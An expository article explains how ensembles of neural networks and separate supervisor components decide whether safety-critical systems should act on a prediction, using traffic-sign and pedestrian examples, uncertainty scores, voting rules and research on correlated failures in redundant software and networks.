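# Checking neural network predictions with ensembles and supervisors in safety-critical systems

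## What do ensembles and supervisors each check?

Ensembles and supervisors are two ways for a running system to decide whether to act on a neural network's prediction. An *ensemble* is a group of models, called *members*, that do the same task and whose outputs the system compares or merges. A *supervisor* is a separate component that judges a prediction and can stop the system from using it. Both are used mostly in safety-critical systems, such as cars, aircraft and medical devices, where a wrong output can injure someone and nobody can test the network beforehand on every input it will receive.

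A traffic-sign network takes a photograph of a roadside sign from a car's camera and scores each type of sign it can recognise. The type with the highest score becomes the prediction. The network in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) chooses among 43 types of German sign. Suppose the sign limits speed to 20 km/h and the network predicts 70, a confusion that *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) describes as frequent. If the software passes on the 70, the car may speed up where it should drive slowly. If a check rejects the 70, the car resorts to a *fallback*, which is whatever its designers have prepared for when there is no usable prediction. The software has to pass on or reject the prediction without access to what the sign really shows.

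### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

A network can give a wrong prediction a high score, so designers cannot use the raw scores as a failure detector. Each score lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1 whatever the camera saw, so the top score is not necessarily the probability that the prediction is right. If the camera sees a round advertisement, or a sign that is missing from the list, the network still has to divide the full 1 among the listed signs, and nearly all of it can go to one of them. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a network that has no category for dogs, so every answer it can return is wrong. They count overconfidence among the main obstacles to dependable systems.

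In *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*, Weiss and Tonella (2021) measured how well the top score separates right predictions from wrong ones on photographs of European traffic signs, many of them of bad quality. With no check, the network was right on 81% of the test images. They then rejected every prediction whose top score fell below a threshold. A lenient threshold kept 89% of the images, and the network was right on 90% of those. A strict threshold kept 75%, and the network was right on 97% of those. Per 1,000 signs, this comes to about 190 errors with no check, 89 with the lenient threshold and a little over 20 with the strict one. The score does separate good predictions from bad, but the last 20 or so errors have high scores. The strict threshold already rejects about 80 correct predictions per 1,000 signs, and raising it further would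 reject more.

Weiss and Tonella also distinguish two sources of error. *Aleatoric* uncertainty lies in the data. For example, a handwritten digit may look like either a 1 or a 4, and only the writer knows which it is, so even an ideal model will get some of these wrong. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from the model, often because its training data left something out. Their example is a four written as a Roman numeral, which is unambiguous but which a network trained only on Arabic digits can't recognize. They suggest that a self-driving car crashed into an overturned truck for this kind of reason, since training sets contain few overturned trucks.

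On the road, mud over the first digit of a speed limit produces aleatoric uncertainty, and a foreign sign of unfamiliar design produces epistemic uncertainty. Better training data would help only with the foreign sign. For the muddy one, the car needs a clearer picture or a fallback. A network can learn from ambiguous training examples to divide its score between 1 and 4, but it has had no such training for the Roman numeral, so its scores are least trustworthy there.

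### Counting what a check lets through

In a system with a supervisor, the *primary model* is the model whose prediction the system would act on. Ferreira and colleagues list other names for the supervisor, including safety monitor, checker, guardian agent and safety bag. They add that it should be simple, because a supervisor as complex as the network it checks is no easier to rely on. In Weiss and Tonella's version, the supervisor computes an uncertainty *u* for each input, which ought to rise with the chance of error, and accepts the prediction if *u* is below a threshold *t*. Otherwise the fallback takes over. For example, the car might stop at the side of the road, or the system might ask a person to classify the image.

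In an example with 1,000 predictions, 50 of them wrong, such a check rejects 40 of the wrong predictions and 95 correct ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| Wrong predictions | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 865 | 135 | 1,000 |

The *acceptance rate*, the share of inputs on which the system uses the prediction, is 86.5%. The *residual error*, the share of accepted predictions that are wrong, is 10 in 865, or 1.2%. Without the check it would have been 5%. Rejecting 135 predictions at random would have left it at about 5%, so the improvement comes entirely from the check rejecting wrong predictions at a higher rate than correct ones. Each of the 95 rejected correct predictions is a *false alarm*. The check rejects only a tenth of all correct predictions, but these false alarms make up about 70% of its rejections. This is common when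 errors are rare, even if the check catches most of them. False alarms can also create danger, since a car that keeps pulling over for signs it read correctly is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

Weiss and Tonella insist on reading accuracy and acceptance rate together. A supervisor that accepted only the hundred clearest signs might reach a residual error of zero but would be useless in a car. They also explain why designers tend to set the threshold by its false alarms. Before deployment, designers have plenty of correct predictions to test the threshold on, but they can't collect a representative sample of the errors the system will make in unfamiliar conditions. They therefore decide what share of correct predictions they are willing to reject (1% for the lenient threshold above, 10% for the strict one) and accept the resulting detection rate.

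Residual error also has a limitation, because it counts every mistake equally. Gao and colleagues point out that mistaking a "School Crossing" sign for a "Cycles Crossing" sign does little harm, since both alert the driver, but reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 is much more dangerous. They therefore rate each confusion by its probability multiplied by its severity. By this measure, a system with a residual error of 1.2% can be safer than one with 1% if its remaining errors are harmless.

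### Three ways to arrange the check

In one arrangement, the members of an ensemble vote and there is no supervisor. Gao and colleagues run three image classifiers of different design on every sign. If two or more return 20, a simple majority rule gives 20. If all three return different signs, the rule gives no output and the system needs a fallback. More refined rules also weigh the members' scores. Flad, Leyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems*, explain why three is the usual number in hardware. Two copies can reveal that one of them is faulty but not which one, whereas with three, the two working copies can outvote the faulty one. The component that counts the votes can also fail, and if there is only one, the whole system fails with it.

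An ensemble of two networks is enough if the system only needs to detect when to stop. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes an airborne system that reads airport signs with two networks, which differ in their architecture, training software and data. A component continuously compares their outputs and blocks them when they differ too much. The designers set the limit so that the system would remain available 95% of the time. The paper calls this component a safety monitor, but I would class it as part of a two-member ensemble because it relies on the difference between the two outputs. That difference is small when both networks misread a sign in the same way, so the component may miss the error.

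The same limit applies to voting in general. Voting detects a mistake only when the members' outputs differ. If one network misreads this particular 20 as a 70 because of quirks in its training, two others with different quirks will probably outvote it. If all three return 70, the vote also returns 70. When several members give the same wrong answer, this is called *false agreement*, and comparing outputs cannot reveal it, however many members there are.

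Unlike an ensemble, a supervisor checks a single primary model by examining the image, the model's scores or the car's circumstances. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* compares each image with the training images of the sign that the network has predicted. If the network reads our 20 sign as a 70, the check measures how well the photograph matches known 70 signs, and a poor match may reveal the error. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) suggests a check that doesn't need the image. It compares the car's GPS position with the area for which the developers built the model, which would detect that a car with a model built for German signs has left Germany.

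Such a supervisor can raise an alarm even when all the members of an ensemble would agree, but it has weaknesses that an ensemble does not. It can reject the reading of 70 but cannot supply the correct reading of 20. And if it looks for unfamiliar inputs, it may miss an ordinary-looking sign that the network gets wrong, because unfamiliarity is only loosely related to error. Ferreira and colleagues stress that some inputs unlike the training data are harmless while some ordinary ones are not, and they recommend judging supervisors by the wrong predictions they catch.

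*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, 2023) describes a method that falls between an ensemble and a supervisor. It merges a network's successive predictions over time and estimates the uncertainty of the merged result. Merging made the sign reader more accurate. Sharp frames can correct an error caused by a blurred one, but because every prediction comes from the same network, a gap in its training data affects all of them.

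The third arrangement adds a supervisor to a voting ensemble, so that each can catch some of the errors the other misses. The vote rejects a prediction when the members disagree about a sign, even if the sign looks ordinary, and the supervisor may reject one when the members agree about a sign that looks strange. Both checks miss a sign that looks ordinary and that the members misread in the same way. How often this happens depends on how much the weaknesses of the two checks overlap, and they may overlap a good deal if the developers built both from the same collection of images. The combination also needs more computing and, if either check alone can reject a prediction, causes more false alarms than either would by itself.

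### Where the idea came from

Voting among redundant parts began in hardware. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, credit the concept to John von Neumann and work out what it could do for computers in space, where repair during operation is impractical. Three identical modules do the same job, and a circuit passes on the majority output. Suppose the voting circuit is perfect and each module works with probability *r*, independently of the others. All three modules work with probability *r*³, and exactly two work with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*), so the trio works with probability 3*r*² − 2*r*³. If each module fails 5% of the time, the trio fails about 0.7% of the time. If *r* is below 0.5, the trio is less reliable than a single module.

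Copying protects against parts that break but not against design mistakes, since every copy of a program contains the same bugs. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming* in 1977 to address this. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as the software counterpart of redundant hardware. Independent teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run on each input, and the system takes a vote. The hope was that teams working apart would make different mistakes, but a 1986 test by John Knight and Nancy Leveson did not support this. Researchers applied the scheme to neural networks in the 1990s. In *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, Partridge and Yates (1996) assumed that every network would make some errors, produced more networks than they needed and then chose the best subset. In *Combining diverse neural nets*,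 Sharkey and Sharkey (1997) noted that safety guidance for conventional software already recommended redundancy and diversity, and applied both to diagnosing faults in a diesel engine. They counted two networks with different weights as the same solution if they failed on the same test inputs, since combining them would gain nothing. Gao and colleagues' three sign readers follow this approach, as does *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026), which proposes reliability measures for ensembles that detect objects.

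## How is agreement between models turned into a decision?

An ensemble runs several networks on the same input. Gao and colleagues' traffic-sign reader uses three networks of different designs, while most ensembles in the research literature use a single design trained several times. In either case, the system combines the networks' outputs into one prediction and one number for how much they agree, then compares that number with a threshold to decide whether to accept the prediction.

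### Several predictions from one design

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) describes the usual method, the *deep ensemble*. Developers train several networks of the same design, five by default, each on the whole training set in random order. Each network starts from different random weights (the numbers that training adjusts). At run time, each network scores the input and the system averages the scores.

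These members share a design and a training set but still differ. The standard explanation, given by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, is that many different settings of the weights fit the training data well, and each random start leads training to a different one. The members have more room to differ further from the training examples, so disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each member its own random sample of the data, a common practice in older ensembles, and the results got worse. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks usually do better with more data.

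The drawback of an ensemble is that five members need five times the computing, memory and storage of one. *Monte Carlo dropout* requires training only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which discourages the units from depending too much on each other. Developers normally disable it after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. The system runs the same input through the network many times, with different units off each time, and treats the results as if they came from different members. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this approximates Bayesian inference, which uses a probability distribution over possible weights instead of a single set of weights.

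The passes in Monte Carlo dropout all use the same trained weights, so they vary around one solution, whereas separately trained networks reach several. Gillis and Trappenberg report that Monte Carlo dropout tends to underestimate uncertainty, particularly on inputs far from the training data. The spread also depends on how many units the developers chose to switch off, which is unrelated to the input.

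Other shortcuts have a similar weakness. In BatchEnsemble, the members share one large set of weights, which each member rescales with a few numbers of its own. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that it performed much like a single network in accuracy and in recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that members adapted from one large pre-trained model also tend to be too alike. Near-copies will agree on almost everything, including their mistakes, so the way the members were produced affects how to interpret the scores below.

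### Scores for a choice between labels

Suppose the five members of an ensemble read two signs, each of which must be either a 20 or a 70. On a muddy sign, all five give 20 a score of 0.60 and 70 a score of 0.40. On a sign of unfamiliar design, three members give 20 a score of 0.98 and the other two give it 0.03. For both signs, the scores average 0.60 for 20 and 0.40 for 70, so the ensemble predicts 20.

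Some agreement scores use *entropy*, which measures how evenly a set of scores is spread over the labels. The formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each label's share of the total. Entropy is 0 if one label has the whole score. With two labels, its maximum is 1 bit, when each has half.

| Score | How the system computes it | Muddy sign: all unsure | Unfamiliar sign: confident but divided |
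|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share | Share of members whose top label is the ensemble's prediction | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Variation ratio | 1 − vote share | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mean softmax | Members' average score for the prediction | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Predictive entropy | Entropy of the averaged scores | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Mutual information | Predictive entropy − average entropy of the members | 0 | 0.81 |

For the muddy sign, each member's prediction has an entropy of 0.97 bits, the same as the averaged prediction, so the mutual information is zero. For the unfamiliar sign, the three members that favour 20 have an entropy of 0.14 bits each and the other two 0.19, for an average of 0.16. Subtracting this from the averaged prediction's 0.97 bits leaves 0.81 bits of mutual information, all of which comes from the members' disagreement.

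Vote share, variation ratio and mutual information therefore distinguish the two signs, while mean softmax and predictive entropy do not, because they depend only on the averaged scores. But the first three measures show no disagreement on the muddy sign. If the scores are well calibrated, four in ten predictions with a score of 0.60 are wrong, and a supervisor that used only votes or mutual information would accept all of them. A supervisor that used mean softmax would reject both signs at any threshold above 0.60. This makes mean softmax safer for deciding whether to act, while mutual information is more useful after a rejection, for telling an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one.

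That diagnosis is only rough. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, point out that the members' average entropy also includes ignorance that all of them share. If every member is unsure because it lacks the same knowledge, mutual information is low and the input seems to be at fault, as with a bad photograph.

### Scores for a number

Some networks output a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead, and two such outputs are almost never identical. Here the system takes the members' average as its prediction and measures agreement by *variance*, the average squared distance from that mean. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had each member *m* output both an estimate μₘ and a variance σₘ² for its own expected error. With *M* members and a mean estimate μ, the ensemble's variance is

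σ² = (1/*M*) Σ σₘ² + (1/*M*) Σ (μₘ − μ)²

The left-hand sum is the uncertainty that the members report, and the right-hand sum is their disagreement. If five members estimate 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 metres, and each reports a variance of 4, the total variance is 4 + 2 = 6, so the standard deviation is about 2.4 metres. If they instead estimate 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 metres, the mean is still 40, but the total variance is 4 + 50 = 54 and the standard deviation is about 7.3 metres. A car could brake early or fall back on radar when the standard deviation is too large for the gap.

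Many systems leave out the members' own variances. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to stand in for slow crash simulations and reported a band of two standard deviations on either side of their mean, based only on how much the networks disagreed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found this simpler measure inferior on a small artificial problem with noisy data. It has the same weakness as the vote on the muddy sign, since members that all predict large errors but give the same estimate would appear certain.

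### Voting on detected objects

An object detector returns a list of labeled boxes, and the ensemble members' lists may differ in length. Before any vote, the system has to work out which boxes refer to the same object. It usually divides the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio called *intersection over union*. Two 10 by 10 boxes, one shifted sideways by 2, share 80 units out of 120, a ratio of 0.67. With a shift of 4, they share 60 out of 140, or 0.43. At the common threshold of 0.5, the system treats the first pair as one object and the second as two.

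In *Ensemble Methods for Object Detection*, Casado-García and Heras proposed a method for combining detectors of any kind, and three voting rules from it have come into use. The system groups boxes that match in label and position. Depending on the rule, it then keeps the groups found by any detector, by at least half of the detectors, or by all of them. Suppose two of three detectors find a pedestrian, and one also reports a cyclist who is only a reflection in a shop window. The "any" rule keeps both, the "half" rule keeps only the pedestrian, and the "all" rule drops both. The "any" rule accepts more false detections in order to miss fewer objects, and the "all" rule does the reverse. With two detectors, "half" and "any" are the same rule.

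The matching step can also cause errors. If two detectors find the same pedestrian but their boxes overlap by only 0.43, too little to count as a match, the "any" rule reports two pedestrians and the "all" rule reports none.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep objects that only one detector finds. *Cost Effective MLaaS Federation* (2022), which merges the results of several commercial cloud services, uses the "any" rule to keep them because stricter rules may remove real objects, and then deletes duplicate boxes. *Ensembling object detectors for image and video data analysis* (2021) discards them, based on the observation that they are generally false. Both choices can be right, since a lenient rule is needed when detectors miss many objects and a strict one when they report many false ones.

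*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* compared the "any", "half" and "all" rules in a driving simulator, using one to five detectors of different design. It scored them by *mean average precision*, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false objects. With four detectors, "half" reached 0.609, "any" 0.588 and "all" 0.493. Adding a fifth detector, the weakest of the set, lowered all three scores. The best single detector scored 0.588, and in this series only the four-detector ensemble with the "half" rule beat it. Mean average precision isn't enough to choose a rule for a car. A missed pedestrian is usually worse than a needless stop, which favours "any" at low speed in a city, but on a motorway sudden braking for a reflection can cause a crash.

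### What independent errors would give

If members made their errors independently, agreement would be very strong evidence that their answer was correct. For example, if three members were each wrong on 10% of inputs in a yes/no task, the majority would be wrong on 2.8% of inputs, according to the formula for three redundant hardware modules with *r* = 0.9.

A system that accepts only unanimous answers makes far fewer errors. All three members are right on 72.9% of inputs and all wrong on 0.1%, so the system accepts 73% of inputs with a residual error of 0.14% (0.1 in 73). The odds that a unanimous answer is correct are 9³ to 1, and each further member that agrees multiplies them by nine. With five members, the residual error falls to about 0.002%, but the acceptance rate drops to 59%. In the three-member case, most rejections are false alarms, because the majority is right on nine-tenths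 of the rejected inputs.

Errors are hardest to detect by comparing models when the task is yes/no, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. When models classify signs into 43 types, two wrong models might choose different types, and their disagreement would show that at least one of them is wrong.

Real ensembles do worse than this baseline, often by a wide margin. In Weiss and Tonella's experiments on small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, a single network was wrong on 18% of images. If errors were independent, at least two of three such networks would be wrong on the same image only 8.6% of the time. The actual ensembles, which had up to 50 members, were still wrong on 13% or 14% of images. On the traffic signs, the ensemble was hardly more accurate than one network. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that ensembles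 depend on members with uncorrelated errors, yet the common practice is to vary only the random starting weights and the order of the training data. With so little variation, an image that is hard for one member will often be hard for the others.

### Which score worked best in practice?

Weiss and Tonella's 2021 study remains a useful comparison of these scores, though its networks are small by current standards. They trained 153 networks to classify handwritten digits, the object photographs and the traffic signs, and formed ensembles of every size from 2 to 50. They also ran Monte Carlo dropout with up to 100 passes per image, and tested it on eight ready-made networks for a task with 1,000 categories. They set each threshold to reject about 1%, 5% or 10% of correct predictions on validation data, which are labelled images kept out of training. They then applied the thresholds to ordinary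 and artificially corrupted test images.

To rank the methods they needed a single figure that rewards both accuracy and acceptance rate. Their *S-score* is the harmonic mean of *A*, the accuracy on accepted inputs, and Δ, the acceptance rate:

*S* = 2*A*Δ / (*A* + Δ)

The S-score is the harmonic mean of *A* and Δ, so it is low if either one is low. For the supervisor that accepts only the 100 clearest of 1,000 signs, *A* = 1 and Δ = 0.1. Their ordinary average is 0.55, but the S-score is 0.18.

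Across the three tasks for which Weiss and Tonella trained networks, ensembles scored by variation ratio had the best average rank, 3.9 among eleven combinations of method and score. The top score of a single network came next at 5.1, ahead of every form of Monte Carlo dropout. Weiss and Tonella concluded that ensembles were the strongest choice overall, although no method was best in every case. The same ensembles came last, at 7.8, when scored by mutual information, so the choice of score mattered at least as much as the choice of method. This may be because mutual information ignores any doubt that the members share, as in the muddy sign example.

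About 20 ensemble members were enough for most scores. Variation ratio needs more for a precise threshold, because with five members it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Weiss and Tonella suggest mean softmax for small ensembles.

The ranking is somewhat suspect because the S-score gives accuracy and acceptance equal weight. On the traffic signs, a single network's top score ranked first, ahead of all the ensembles. The table shows S-scores calculated from Weiss and Tonella's rounded results for ordinary traffic-sign images, at the same lenient and strict thresholds as before.

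| Traffic-sign system | Accuracy on accepted signs | Acceptance rate | S-score | S-score with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, no check | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.895 | 0.842 |
| One network, lenient threshold | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.895 | 0.898 |
| One network, strict threshold | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.846 | 0.916 |
| Ensemble, lenient threshold | 0.94 | about 0.85 | 0.893 | 0.921 |

Under the plain S-score, a system that acts on every prediction scores as well as one whose supervisor halves the error. The strict threshold scores lowest, although it leaves the least residual error. Using the ensemble at the lenient threshold cuts residual error from 10% to 6% but does not raise the score. Weiss and Tonella also define a weighted version, (1 + β²)*A*Δ / (β²*A* + Δ), where *A* is accuracy, Δ is the acceptance rate, and a β below 1 gives accuracy more weight. With β = 0.5, the unchecked network scores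 lowest. For a safety-critical system, it is simpler to fix the residual error that the designers can tolerate and compare acceptance rates at that level.

### Would one larger model do as well?

Weiss and Tonella compared their ensembles with single networks the size of one member, so the ensembles used many times more computing power. The designers of a real system could use that power for one larger network instead. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of four image classifiers with a single network of the same family, four times as wide. The ensemble and the wide network performed nearly identically overall, and they improved on a single small network for largely the same images. Ensemble members disagreed more on unfamiliar images, but only by as much as their individual uncertainty would predict, which weakened the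 case for using disagreement as a separate warning.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) proves a version of this for simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. If each member is large enough to fit its training data exactly, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. The variance between members then measures how far a member's prediction is likely to be from the wide network's. Disagreement is therefore a sign that a larger model might answer differently, which is still useful to know at run time, but it doesn't necessarily mean that training data was missing.

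More recent results on language models are mixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that when training text is limited, training two models of 300 million parameters works better beyond a certain size than training one of 600 million. An ensemble of three models also outperformed the projected limit for a single model of any size. One explanation the paper offers is that a single model tends to learn only one of several useful patterns in the data, while separately trained models happen to learn different ones.

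Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two or three models with two kinds of larger single model. One kind had the same total number of parameters as the ensemble and the same training data, and the other had the same total training compute. For a pair, the ideal compute-matched single model has about 1.4 times the parameters of each member and 1.4 times the training text. Most of the ensembles predicted text less well than the larger model, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and some ensembles outperformed the single model on specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas.

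Their explanation is also relevant to false agreement. They divide a member's avoidable error into a part that averaging removes, which shows up as disagreement, and a part that remains in the ensemble. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the remaining part shrinks faster, so disagreement reveals a growing share of the members' avoidable error. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle.

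The evidence conflicts on whether ensembles of small networks handle distribution shift better than a single larger network. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites experiments in which the ensembles clearly did better on shifted data, even though results on familiar data were similar. This contradicts the findings of Abe and colleagues.

A designer with a fixed computing budget can't assume that five small networks will be more accurate than one large one. The stronger argument for the ensemble is that agreement between its members provides a check on each prediction, but the large network's own top score can also serve as a check. Average accuracy or loss isn't enough to choose between them, because two systems with the same average can differ in how many of their errors pass the acceptance threshold. The designer has to tune both to the same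 acceptance rate on data from the intended use and count the wrong predictions that each one accepts.

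## How much does agreement prove when models share errors?

When two models agree on a yes/no question, they are either both right or both wrong. How much their agreement proves depends on the rate of *co-failure*, in which all members of an ensemble are wrong on the same input. The members' individual error rates don't determine this rate. Two models that are each wrong on 5% of inputs might never be wrong together, or they might be wrong on exactly the same inputs.

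### Two models

To measure how strongly errors go together, write a 1 for every test input that a model gets wrong and a 0 for every input it gets right. The *error correlation* ρ between two models is the ordinary correlation between their columns of ones and zeros. The average of each column is the model's error rate, *p*₁ or *p*₂, and its standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The product of the two columns is 1 only where both models are wrong, so the average of the product is the co-failure rate. A correlation is the average product minus the product of the averages, divided by both standard deviations:

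ρ = (P(both wrong) − *p*₁*p*₂) / √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Solving for the co-failure rate gives

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this identity to pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the rate at which both models would be wrong if their errors were independent, and the term with ρ is the increase due to shared errors. The rate at which both are wrong can't exceed the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂, because it counts only claims that the more accurate model also gets wrong.

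Suppose two networks decide whether there is a pedestrian in a picture. One is wrong on 10% of pictures and the other on 5%.

| | Independent errors | ρ = 0.3 | Upper limit (ρ = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 0.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Both right | 85.5% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Networks disagree | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| Residual error if the system accepts agreed answers | 0.6% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| Share of the better network's errors that disagreement reveals | 90% | 51% | 0% |

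At the upper limit, the pair does worse than the better network alone. The better network is wrong on 5% of all pictures. The pair rejects 5% of the pictures, all of which the better network got right, and is wrong on 5.3% of the rest.

The two networks agree more often when they share more errors. They agree on 86% of pictures if their errors are independent and on 95% if their errors overlap as much as possible. High agreement can therefore be a bad sign. If designers know both error rates from tests, they can calculate the co-failure rate of a yes/no pair as (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *D*)/2, where *D* is the share of inputs on which the two disagree. With error rates of 10% and 5%, a disagreement rate of 10% means that both are wrong on about 2.5% of inputs. This method needs no labels from the running system, but the error rates from the tests must hold there too.

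With more than two possible answers, both networks can be wrong and still disagree, so the co-failure rate is only an upper limit on the rate of false agreement. If the two networks classify traffic signs and give the same wrong answer in half of their joint errors, then at ρ = 0.3 about 1.4% of their agreed answers are wrong, compared with 2.7% if they gave the same wrong answer every time both erred.

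Gorbett and colleagues point out that a less correlated partner can also have a higher error rate, which can cancel the benefit of the lower correlation. For example, if the network that is wrong on 10% of pictures gets a new partner that is wrong on 15%, and the correlation drops from 0.3 to 0.1, both networks are wrong together on 2.6% of pictures, slightly more than before. The residual error rises from 2.7% to 3.2%, and the acceptance rate falls from 90% to 80%.

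### Why separately built versions fail together

Errors can be correlated even if nobody copied from anybody else. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved that programs written in complete isolation have correlated errors if some inputs are harder than others.

Their model starts from all the programs that people might write for one specification. The difficulty θ(*x*) of an input *x* is the share of those programs that fail on it. A program picked at random fails on *x* with probability θ(*x*), and two programs picked separately both fail on it with probability θ(*x*)². For any given input, their failures are independent. But the system doesn't know which input comes next. Averaged over inputs, one program fails with probability E[θ], and two fail together with probability

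E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The programs fail together more often than independence predicts unless every input that occurs in practice is equally difficult.

Suppose 95% of inputs are easy, with a 1% chance that any given version fails, and the other 5% are hard, with an 80% chance. A single version fails on 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 4.95% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0495², or 0.25%, of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.8² = 3.2%, about 13 times as many, and the error correlation is 0.63. A failure of one version is strong evidence that the input is hard, which raises the chance that the other fails from 5% to 65%.

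Adding voters hardly helps a majority vote here. A majority of three versions is wrong on 4.5% of inputs, a majority of five on 4.7%, and a very large vote on 5.0%, slightly worse than one version alone. Most versions are wrong on a hard input, so a larger vote is more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where seven versions did better than any larger number. Requiring unanimity works better, because each added version has a 20% chance of getting a hard input right and breaking agreement on a wrong answer. For yes/no answers, the error rate among accepted answers is 3.3% with two versions, 2.7% with three and 1.8% with five, at acceptance rates of 97%, 95% and 92%.

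Eckhardt and Lee also tried a much milder case, in which the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000 and even the hardest inputs cause only a tenth of all versions to fail. To bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, designers would need 17 versions, compared with five if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had to guess how difficult the inputs were, since nobody had data on this in 1985.

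The argument also applies when the versions are trained neural networks rather than programs written by people. Each training run produces one of the many networks that the same recipe could produce, and the difficulty of an image is the share of runs that would misclassify it. This probably explains why Weiss and Tonella's large ensembles gained so little on the object photographs, because averaging many members cannot correct the prediction for an image that most training runs get wrong in the same way.

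Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that developers of a new program are unlikely to learn its difficulty function, which gives the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on each input, because that would require many separately written versions. The function is easier to estimate for neural networks, because a developer can train dozens of them automatically and count how many fail on each labelled test image. These counts don't measure difficulty on images outside the test set.

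The theorem is about the average over all possible pairs, and a particular pair can do better or worse. Two programs may happen to fail on entirely separate inputs and so never fail together. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to a fair coin that comes up heads twice in a row.

### Building versions differently on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's versions all come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the developers have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and a version built by method A and one built by method B fail together with probability

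E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two methods can fail together less often than independence predicts. This happens when the inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B. In the example above, if method B has the same share of hard inputs as method A, but different ones, each version still fails on 4.95% of inputs. The co-failure rate, however, drops from 3.2% to about 0.09%, roughly a third of the rate for independent errors.

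In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood extends the argument to redundant hardware whose chance of failure varies with its surroundings. For example, two identical cameras both do badly in fog, but a camera and a radar do badly in different conditions.

The covariance can be negative, but a given pair of methods won't necessarily make it so. For systems that fail only if every version fails, Littlewood and Miller derived the best way to distribute different methods among the versions. For a two-out-of-three vote, they found no comparably simple rule without relying on conditions that nobody can check in practice. Experiments are needed to find out which differences between neural networks reduce their shared errors.

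### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program reads simulated radar echoes, computes 240 intermediate yes/no results, and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a carefully tested reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

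Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million inputs. The worst failed on 9,656.

However, at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson published, about 127 such inputs would be expected. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, compared with fewer than one expected under independence, and eight failed together on two inputs. The excess of joint failures was about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it.

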